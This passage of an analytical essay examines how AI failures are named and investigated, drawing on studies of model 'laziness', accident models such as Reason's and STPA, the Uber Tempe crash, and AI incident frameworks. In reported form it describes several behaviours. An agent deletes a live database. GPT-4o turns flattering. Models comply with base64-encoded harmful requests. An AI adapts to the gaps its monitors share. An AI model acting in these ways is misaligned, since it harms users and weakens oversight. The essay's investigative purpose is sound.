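| The instruction dropped out of the input or had too little effect | Inspect the input, then move the instruction to the end and rerun |
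| The model cannot do the task | Try smaller versions of the task, and allow more reasoning |

Proof that the model can do the task rules out only the last row. Calling the model lazy also implies a motive. People hold back effort because work is tiring or dull, but nobody has identified a similar burden that a language model avoids by writing 300 words instead of 1,000. The company that pays for the computing does save money, so any motive behind a low-cost setting is the company's.

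### The winter-break hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, some had noticed it refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on X, wrote that "this certainly isn't intentional", and said it was looking into a fix.

Some users proposed a "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December and so did less itself when its instructions contained a December date. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo by giving it the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. The mean length of the answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5 per cent less. A t-test, which compares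 two means, gave a probability below 0.00000023 of a difference that large arising by chance.

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow a normal distribution, which the t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. His objection to the t-test is fairly weak, because with 477 answers in each group the means are almost normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the effect, which is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on how many answers they collected. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so a replication would need roughly 140 answers for each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference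 as large as the one he reported.

OpenAI would have learned little about the complaints even from a firm result. Lynch measured only length, and a program that is 5 per cent shorter may work just as well. Users were complaining about refusals and unfinished work, which a 5 per cent change in length is too small to explain. CIO Dive also reports that Zou, one of the Stanford and Berkeley researchers who had found in July that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting worse at some tasks over time, connected the complaints with unintended changes of that kind, which do not depend on the date.

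In January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said would reduce cases of "laziness" in which the model does not complete a task. Here "laziness" refers only to unfinished work, whatever the cause.

### Short answers to long requests

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) uses "laziness" in much the same way, for answers that stop early or skip parts of a request. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model requests with explicit requirements, first with default instructions, then with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible.

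| Model and request | Words by default | Words when told to be exhaustive | Missing from the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | Two-thirds of the length |
| GPT-4o, 8 to 10 problems in AI alignment | 299 | 269 | At least 3 problems |
| GPT-4o, five topics in quantum physics | 313 | 552 | 2 topics |
| DeepSeek, the same five topics | 152 | 414 | About 70% of the expected content |
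| DeepSeek, 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

The first row best supports the word "lazy". GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the request asked for 1,000, although it could write 988. But the evidence is weak because the table gives only one word count for each condition, and the second set of answers also used more random word selection, so the added instruction was not the only change. In the second row, the answer was slightly shorter with the instruction to be exhaustive.

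Ma and Liu suspect, but did not test, that developers penalised long-winded answers too heavily during training. If they are right, the model was doing what training had rewarded. Few people would call an employee lazy for writing half a page if his manager had always sent back anything longer, and the manager could fix the problem by changing what she rewards.

A model can also skip items because small error rates add up. If it follows each instruction 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will follow a list of ten instructions in full only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten only about 15 per cent of the time. Having the model check its answer against the instructions and repair it doubled the success rate. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because in a separate test by Ma and Liu,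 GPT-4o still recalled all 12 starting facts correctly after 140 turns full of distracting text.

### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

For a model that reasons before it answers, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in its reasoning is a more direct measure of effort. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple measured this with puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the moves needed. The other three puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and the models whose token limit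 they report could use up to 64,000 tokens.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. The models' reasoning at first got longer with the puzzles, but it began to shorten near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly well below their length limits. The drop in length was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call this a decline in "reasoning effort" and infer a limit on how far such reasoning scales. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which later re-examined two of the puzzles, describes the drop in more human terms and suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish and reduced their effort accordingly.

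Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus. Listing a Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long". The original experiment also included river puzzles with more than five pairs, which are impossible with a boat for three, and counted every answer to them as a failure.

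Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. The main result still held. Hanoi accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes fewer than 3,000 tokens, and most models failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The records of the Hanoi attempts count against this as a full explanation. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left an incomplete but correct list.

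Calling the models lazy implies that more reasoning would have solved the puzzles, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have. On the puzzles they could solve, the models reasoned longer as the work increased, and their reasoning became shorter only around the sizes where they were failing anyway. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for two of the puzzles in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. A person who had given up because the search was tedious should have done better once they no longer needed to search.

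When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. The models apparently knew the method but could not carry out hundreds of steps by hand without a mistake. Letting them write and run the program is a practical remedy, but Shojaee and colleagues reject it for their purposes because they wanted to test the reasoning itself.

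### Reasoning effort in newer models

More recent models don't show one consistent pattern. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, finds that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty for nearly every model. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) finds something closer to the Apple result on very hard mathematics. In failed attempts, the average output of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 101,700 tokens on the easiest level to 73,900 on the hardest, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategy more often, and the paper's preferred interpretation is that they abandon individual lines of reasoning sooner. But Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

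If laziness caused most failures, failed attempts should be shorter than successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 translate a logic textbook into a form that a computer can check. The median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. Hard items probably cause both the long reasoning and the failures, but the figures rule out the simple explanation that the model fails because it does not try for long.

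The other part of the definition, having a reason to make the effort, is easier to vary in an experiment. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with a limited token budget and different marks for each question. A student short of time would work hardest on the questions worth most, but the models hardly did so. The correlation between tokens spent and marks available was never above 0.11. With 20 questions, the correlation between tokens spent and a question's position was −0.48, so later questions tended to get fewer tokens. A skimpy last answer would look like laziness to an examiner who saw only that answer, but the cause would be how the model had spent its budget on earlier questions.

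Users can often set how much a model reasons. Kimi K3 offers four levels, from none to maximum, and *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that moving up a level did not always make the model more successful. Anyone who wants to call an agent lazy should therefore first record the setting and check whether a higher one changes the result.

Comparisons with humans need similar care. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), models tended to produce more reasoning on the puzzles that took people longer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that such a correlation mixes noticing that a problem is hard with continuing to work on it. As its title indicates, people stop working sooner than models do.

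### A manual of machine disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) borrows from psychiatry to list 32 disorders of AI in seven groups, which range from failures of knowledge to the corruption of values. Watson and Hessami started with known failures such as hallucination and reward hacking, collected published accounts of strange AI behaviour, and arranged the recurring patterns on the model of a psychiatric manual. Each entry has diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue and possible remedies. To qualify, a disorder must be persistent, impair the system's function and have a plausible cause specific to AI.

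Two entries in Watson and Hessami's scheme concern effort. A system with Obsessive-Computational Disorder gets stuck in useless, repetitive reasoning. They offer this as one possible diagnosis for Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran up bills in 2023 by repeating the same tasks. A system with Bunkering Laconia withdraws and becomes terse or uncooperative, which is close to what users mean by "lazy". They list this as a possible diagnosis for Bing Chat, which began ending long conversations with a fixed line in February 2023.

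Watson and Hessami stress that the framework is "analogical, not literal" and that they do not claim machines are conscious or suffer. They say it gives engineers a shared vocabulary and helps them anticipate new failures and find remedies. At one point, though, they suggest that the syndromes may be "not merely metaphorical" because they could match predictable breakdowns inside the models.

Unlike many proposed taxonomies, this one includes a small test of agreement. Twelve volunteers read 20 short case descriptions and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average they matched the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time, and two self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70. The first figure is inflated because each volunteer's own choice helps to decide which answer is most popular. Twelve people guessing at random among three options would score about 48 per cent. Choosing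 from a prepared list of three is also far easier than choosing from 32. Each option came with a plain explanation, such as "Gets stuck in useless, repetitive reasoning loops", so the volunteers may have been agreeing about the explanations rather than the diagnostic labels.

Two of Watson and Hessami's cases were software bugs, although their definition of a disorder excludes simple bugs. In March 2023, a caching fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes, and the possible diagnoses for that case include systematically pursuing the opposite of one's goals. Watson and Hessami also report that long chats had triggered Bing Chat's safety limits. An engineer who knows that can adjust the limits, but one given only a diagnosis of withdrawal would look for the cause inside the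 model.

### McDermott's warning about names

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticised this sort of naming in AI in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, calling it "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that programmers named parts of their programs after what they wanted them to do, such as "understand", and the name then misled them into believing that the program did it. Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026) describes the remedy as a neutral label such as "G0034", which leaves the programmer to show what the part does.

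McDermott was writing about the names of abilities, but the names of defects, such as laziness and madness, carry the same risk. Calling a system lazy implies that it could do the work. Watson and Hessami use the name Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome for systems so moralistic that they become useless, which implies that these systems have an enlarged superego. If we called the disorder G0034 instead, the label would refer only to a system that refuses or distorts harmless requests, and a developer would start by looking at its instructions and safety training.

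A vivid name can still be useful because it spreads easily. In 2023, people with scattered complaints about refusals, missing code and short lists began using the same word, "lazy", which everybody understood, and OpenAI responded within weeks. "Fails to meet explicit requirements" is more accurate but would have spread less easily. The clinical names lack this advantage, since few people would recognise Bunkering Laconia without an explanation. "Lazy" works well as the title of a complaint, as long as whoever investigates it treats the cause as unknown.

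## How accident models apply to AI systems

Labels such as "slip", "violation" and "lazy" lead investigators to look for the cause of a failure in the system that acted. Rail and air accident investigators usually also examine the equipment, the supervision and the company behind the act. Their methods are attractive for AI because investigators can often find records of permissions, alarms and staffing even when they have no record of what the system intended.

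### Active failures and latent conditions

In James Reason's Swiss-cheese model, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, because no defence works all the time. When a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice usually stops it. An accident happens when a hazard gets through every slice.

Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts closest to the accident, such as a train driver passing a red signal. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that design, management or maintenance introduced earlier, sometimes years before the accident. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that latent conditions can cause an accident on their own. Both space shuttle disasters resulted from management decisions before launch, and neither crew did anything unsafe.

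In this model, each failed defence is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. Any accident has endless such causes. For example, an injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home. Hopkins therefore recommends focusing on the causes that somebody could have controlled.

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's command was the active failure. The latent conditions included an unrestricted access token, an API with no undo, and rules that existed only as text in the agent's instructions. Two investigators should be able to draw up similar lists of these factors even if they disagree about whether the agent's error was a slip.

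The list does not explain why the agent issued the command, though. When the actor is a person, Reason's model also calls for an explanation of the unsafe act. If an operator misread a dial, the investigator checks whether the dial was badly lit. For an agent, the investigator would look for whatever in its input or training made the command likely.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Few AI failures have had such a thorough public investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, examined the sensor logs, the video of the operator and the records of what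 was playing on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at 44 mph |
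| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" (unknown object) and vehicle by turns | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software began a one-second pause in braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
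| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator began to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road.

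Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking by one second because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator a chance to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a real car and a dummy, the car also either avoided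 the dummy or slowed significantly.

The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had put two employees in each car until the previous autumn, but dropped the second after a tablet made note-taking easier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The test group had no safety division or formal safety plan.

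The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. In Reason's terms, the probable cause is an active failure and most of the contributing factors are latent conditions. But-for reasoning doesn't support this ranking, since either an attentive operator or the factory braking would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB's recommendations don't follow it either, because they were addressed to regulators, the state, an association of licensing authorities and Uber, which could change the conditions under which the next operator would work.

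### HFACS and the question of who was driving

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's idea into a coding scheme. Shappell and Wiegmann described it in 2000, and the aviation industry uses it to sort the causes of accidents into four levels. Ezell and colleagues give an example of each level, such as skill-based errors for unsafe acts and environmental factors for preconditions. The Tempe crash fits the levels in two ways, depending on who counts as the driver:

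| HFACS level | If the operator was the driver | If the software was the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | She watched a show instead of the road | It mispredicted the woman's path and delayed braking |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She worked alone with automation that seldom needed her | Its design discarded an object's history at each reclassification |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | The operator was not watching the road |
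| Organisational influences | Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan | Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan |

The operator's inattention is an unsafe act in one column and a failure of supervision in the other, so two coders could agree on every fact in the NTSB's report and still have a low kappa. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot's acts clearly belong at the lowest level, but for an AI system the coding guide has to specify whose acts belong there. The same problem arises whenever a person approves an AI agent's commands before they run.

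The organisational level is the same in both columns because it describes the company, which consists of people however the coder treats the software. The lowest level is harder to transfer because it contains skill-based errors, a category from human psychology that is hard to apply to a machine for the same reason as the slip.

### When defences fail together

A row of cheese slices suggests that each extra slice makes an accident much less likely. That is true if the holes line up only by chance. Suppose three defences each miss 10 per cent of hazards, independently of one another. The share of hazards that all three miss is:

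0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that 2 per cent of hazards defeat all three defences, while each defence still misses 10 per cent overall. Each must then miss (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.16 per cent, of the remaining hazards. If the defences are independent for those, the share that all three miss is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05 per cent

This is about 20 times the first figure, although a test of any single defence would give the same result as before. It also changes which improvements are worth paying for:

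| Change | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with shared hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Three defences | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth defence of the same quality | 0.01% | 2.00% |
| Keep three, but halve the hazards that defeat all of them | Does not apply | 1.07% |

In the last row, each defence still misses 10 per cent overall, so the gain comes entirely from the reduced overlap. A safety team that tests its defences one at a time would notice neither the problem nor the improvement.

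The defences in Tempe were far from independent. The software left its hardest cases to the operator, so she had to be alert when it failed. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people become worse at detecting automation failures as those failures become rarer, so better software could weaken the human defence. The operator had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also removed another defence by setting the driving system to disable the Volvo's emergency braking whenever the system was on.

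Hopkins acknowledges in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another and says this is not a flaw in the model. He is right, because the model doesn't require barriers to be independent. But anyone who counts the barriers without checking for shared causes of failure will overestimate how safe the system is.

Developers of language models face this problem when they use one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard,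 the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

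Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. These figures also measure how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses. They do apply to a checker that works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches. When both models are wrong, such a checker would approve 60 per cent of the errors at the Helm rate, compared with 33 per cent if the models chose their wrong answers at random.

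Kim and colleagues found, as expected, that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models, whose right answers conflicted with its own wrong ones. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates of shared errors may have changed, but the link between accuracy and shared errors is a reason to measure the rates again rather than assume they have fallen.

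The effects of shared judgements can also accumulate across many decision-makers. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm use a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, but in the simulation around 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm should reject, so not all of the difference is error. But when models make similar judgements, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere.

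If an AI system adapts to the defences around it, for example by learning which actions a monitor flags, its behaviour can shift towards the gaps that the defences share. This further breaks the assumption that the defences fail independently.

### The dispute over Reason's model

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, accuses Reason of reinventing an old idea. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich compared an industrial accident to a row of dominoes, starting with the worker's ancestry and ending with the injury. Leveson argues that Reason's Swiss cheese model changes the metaphor but still describes a chain in which each failure leads to the next. According to Hopkins, she also says that the model focuses on a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors and overlooks causes that arose years before the accident.

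Hopkins answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest if nothing else changes. The failure of a defence is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next defence should normally stop the hazard. He can also easily answer the complaint about old causes, since a latent condition may by definition lie dormant for years. Reason's description of the model supports Hopkins on these points.

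Leveson's complaint is stronger when applied to the picture of the slices. Real defences can influence one another, as the reliable software in Tempe probably influenced the operator's attention. Hopkins himself cites a case in which the failure of one barrier caused the others to fail. A row of separate slices does not show that influence, so an investigator has to find it by other means.

Sidney Dekker, who argues for a new approach to safety in *Safety Differently* (2015), criticises the model's philosophy. He associates it with Descartes and Newton, and particularly with the belief that a large effect needs an equally large cause. He argues that this belief misleads investigators because small, ordinary decisions can lead to disasters. Hopkins replies that Newton's third law concerns forces. It implies that a trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force, but not that this force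 is equal to the death that follows. He also rejects Dekker's claim that the model accepts human error as a final explanation, because the model requires investigators to look for the causes of the error in the workplace and the organisation.

Dekker also warns that hindsight distorts investigations. Hopkins accepts this when the aim is to assign blame, but says hindsight is an advantage when the aim is prevention, because it reveals things the people involved could not have known. That argument works well for the accident under investigation, but less well for deciding what to fix before anything goes wrong. After the PocketOS deletion, it was clear that the API needed an undo, but an engineer reviewing the API a month earlier would have needed some other way to discover this.

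### Control loops in STAMP and STPA

Leveson's model, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system rather than to a chain of failures. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, acts on a process, receives feedback about it and needs an accurate picture of its state. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the feedback is missing or the picture is wrong.

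Hopkins sees nothing wrong with this approach and considers it very similar to Reason's. The two overlap, but they lead investigators to look for different things. In Tempe, the pause in braking and the deactivation of the Volvo's system both worked as Uber had designed them, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found none, even though both can be called holes in the defences.

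System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a STAMP-based method for finding hazards that analysts can use before any accident has happened. They name the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, and work out how each control action could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because it is absent when needed, present when harmful, badly timed, or too short or too long. Analysts then look for conditions that would lead to these unsafe actions.

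One loop in the test car ran between the operator and the vehicle. She could brake or steer, and her feedback came from the road ahead, a tablet and the software's alerts. Here is how STPA would examine her braking:

| Way in which braking can be unsafe | Example in the test car |
|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The operator does not brake for a hazard that the software has left to her |
| Present when harmful | She brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits her |
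| Badly timed | She brakes only after looking up from the tablet |
| Too short or too long | She releases the brake before a pedestrian has crossed |

The second row shows that more braking is not always safer. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

For the first row, an analyst would check how the operator could learn that the software was leaving her to handle a hazard. Uber's design gave her no alert when the pause in braking began. An alert then would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, probably still too late, since she looked up about a second before impact and could not avoid the collision, so she needed the feedback earlier. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The reports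 also repair a second loop, in which supervisors were meant to control operators' conduct but rarely looked at the evidence of it.

STPA suits AI partly because it uses the same terms for people and machines, and it doesn't require a theory of what an agent intends. An analyst at Railway could have listed "delete a storage volume" as a control action and "the volume is live" as a condition that makes it harmful. The analyst would then have checked whether the person or agent had any way to know which volume was live, and whether a mistaken deletion could be undone.

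Determining the controller's picture of the process is harder. Uber's logs recorded it directly, including the moment when the software represented the woman as a stationary bicycle, but there is no such log for a language model. An investigator can read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. STPA is therefore better at finding missing safeguards around an AI agent than at explaining why the agent issued a particular command.

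### A framework for incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents. Like HFACS, it treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They group the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, with cognitive errors closest to the incident.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions.

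Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a customer-support agent might normally look up a buyer's order history before giving advice. If the database rejects the request because of a rate limit, the agent may give generic advice instead. The model hasn't changed since the previous call, so retraining it would be an unusual fix.

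Some causes fit both groups. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. This is sensible for someone repairing one agent, but it makes coders less likely to agree, because they may have different remedies in mind.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues follow a 2017 scheme by Xing and colleagues that divides them into four stages, and illustrate each with a coding agent that has to add payments through Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application:

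| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent misses an input or gives it too little attention | It overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the application receives requests) and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | It fails to identify what an input means for the task | It doesn't realise that subscriptions require repeated billing |
| Decision-making | It chooses badly among possible actions | It builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one |
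| Action execution | It carries out the steps badly | It leaves out proper error handling |

Investigators need different records for each diagnosis. For system factors, they need the scaffolding's logs and the system's documentation and change history. For contextual factors, they need the user's requests, the web pages and other material the agent received, and details of its tools, such as versions, permissions and errors. The model's written reasoning, responses and actions help with all three groups, as do timestamps and similar details.

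Investigators have the least evidence for identifying cognitive errors. Apart from what they need to rerun the incident, the framework's table lists only three kinds of records that help: the agent's reasoning, its responses and actions, and those accompanying details. The responses and actions show what the agent did, so investigators rely mostly on its written reasoning, which can be unreliable.

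The records may also be deleted or never stored. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent handles money.

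### Do the four stages imply human thinking?

Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour. They intend the labels to suggest hypotheses, and do not assume that agents have humanlike cognition or that the four stages perfectly match what agents do.

The stages correspond to actual steps in the Tempe software, which handled detection, prediction and planning separately. Its sensors detected the woman, so observation worked. It misclassified her and mispredicted her path, which corresponds to a failure of understanding. The pause in braking came from a decision rule, and the car carried out the resulting plan. Because these steps were distinct, engineers could repair them separately after the crash. They let the software keep an object's history, added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians and removed the pause.

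A language model has no known parts that correspond to stages such as observation and understanding. The same network produces the text that describes a file, the plan for changing it and the command that makes the change. Saying that an agent failed at understanding rather than observation therefore goes beyond the observable flaw and makes a claim about the agent's internal process. That claim may be true, even if the process does not resemble a person's.

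Suppose the payment agent writes code that charges subscribers once instead of every month. The agent may have overlooked the part of the request that mentions subscriptions, misinterpreted it, or planned the repeat charge and then left it out. These errors occur at three different stages but produce identical code. Someone classifying the error from the code alone would face the same problem that Panko and Halverson did with the wrong sign in a spreadsheet. Ezell and colleagues do not report testing whether investigators can agree on the stages.

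An example from Ezell and colleagues shows how a label can mislead an investigator. Some AI systems comply with a harmful request written in base64, a standard text encoding, although they refuse the same request in plain English. Ezell and colleagues classify this as a failure of understanding, because the system does not recognise the encoded text as malicious. But a system that carries out the request must have decoded it well enough to act on it. Its safety training may have covered plain requests but not carried over to encoded ones. In that case the cause is a system factor, and making the model better at reading base64 could make the problem worse.

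The denial succeeds to the extent that investigators can test the labels as hypotheses. An investigator could rerun the payment task, as with a suspected lapse, changing one thing at a time:

- If pointing out the line about subscriptions fixes the code, the agent probably gave that line too little weight, which supports an observation error.
- If the agent repeats the line correctly but fixes the code only when told that subscriptions need monthly charges, an understanding error is more likely.
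- If its plan includes monthly charges but the code does not, the failure came during execution, at least as far as the written plan shows.

A reminder may help for several reasons at once, but the results would still help an investigator choose among a more prominent instruction, an explanation of subscriptions, and an automatic comparison of the code with the plan. If no rerun can distinguish between two stages, the investigator loses little by recording only the missing charge.

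## How incident databases and risk repositories assign causes

People who maintain public incident databases work mostly from news reports and cannot rerun an agent to see why it failed, but many still record a cause. Researchers and policymakers count those causes to decide which failures deserve attention, so it matters how the maintainers assign them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) separates schemes that record why an incident happened from schemes that record what harm it caused. Harm is often easier to report than cause. A PocketOS customer would have known that the service was down, but not why the agent had deleted the database. Cause and harm also vary independently. A chatbot that misstates a drug dose and one that misstates a film's release date may have failed for the same reason, though only the first is likely to hurt anyone.

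### The AI Incident Database and GMF

The AI Incident Database collects public reports and groups those about the same event into one numbered incident. It held 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026, when Wang and colleagues took a copy. Its editors accept any event of alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system, so they don't have to establish that the system was at fault.

The database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A percentage based on one of these taxonomies therefore describes only the incidents someone chose to annotate, which may not be typical of the rest.

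The taxonomy that deals most directly with causes is GMF, short for goals, methods and failures. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for coders who have little technical information. News reports nearly always reveal what a system was for, sometimes reveal how it worked, and seldom reveal why it failed. GMF coders start with what they know and work towards what they don't:

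1. They label the system's goal, such as "Translation", from the reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods other coders recorded, such as a transformer neural network.
3. They combine those records with technical knowledge to choose the likely method in the new case.
4. They look up incidents with similar goals and methods, and choose the likely failure causes in the same way.

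Typical failure causes include "Distributional Bias", where the training data do not represent the cases the system is used on, and "Concept Drift", where the world changes after training. These labels refer to data and engineering, so a coder can apply them without deciding what the system intended. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to a passage in the reports and explains the choice in a comment.

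By November 2022, expert annotators had coded 41 incidents, or 12.4 per cent of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes to each incident, and marked 48.68 per cent of all labels "known". That is almost exactly the share they would have reached by marking every goal and method "known" and every failure cause "potential":

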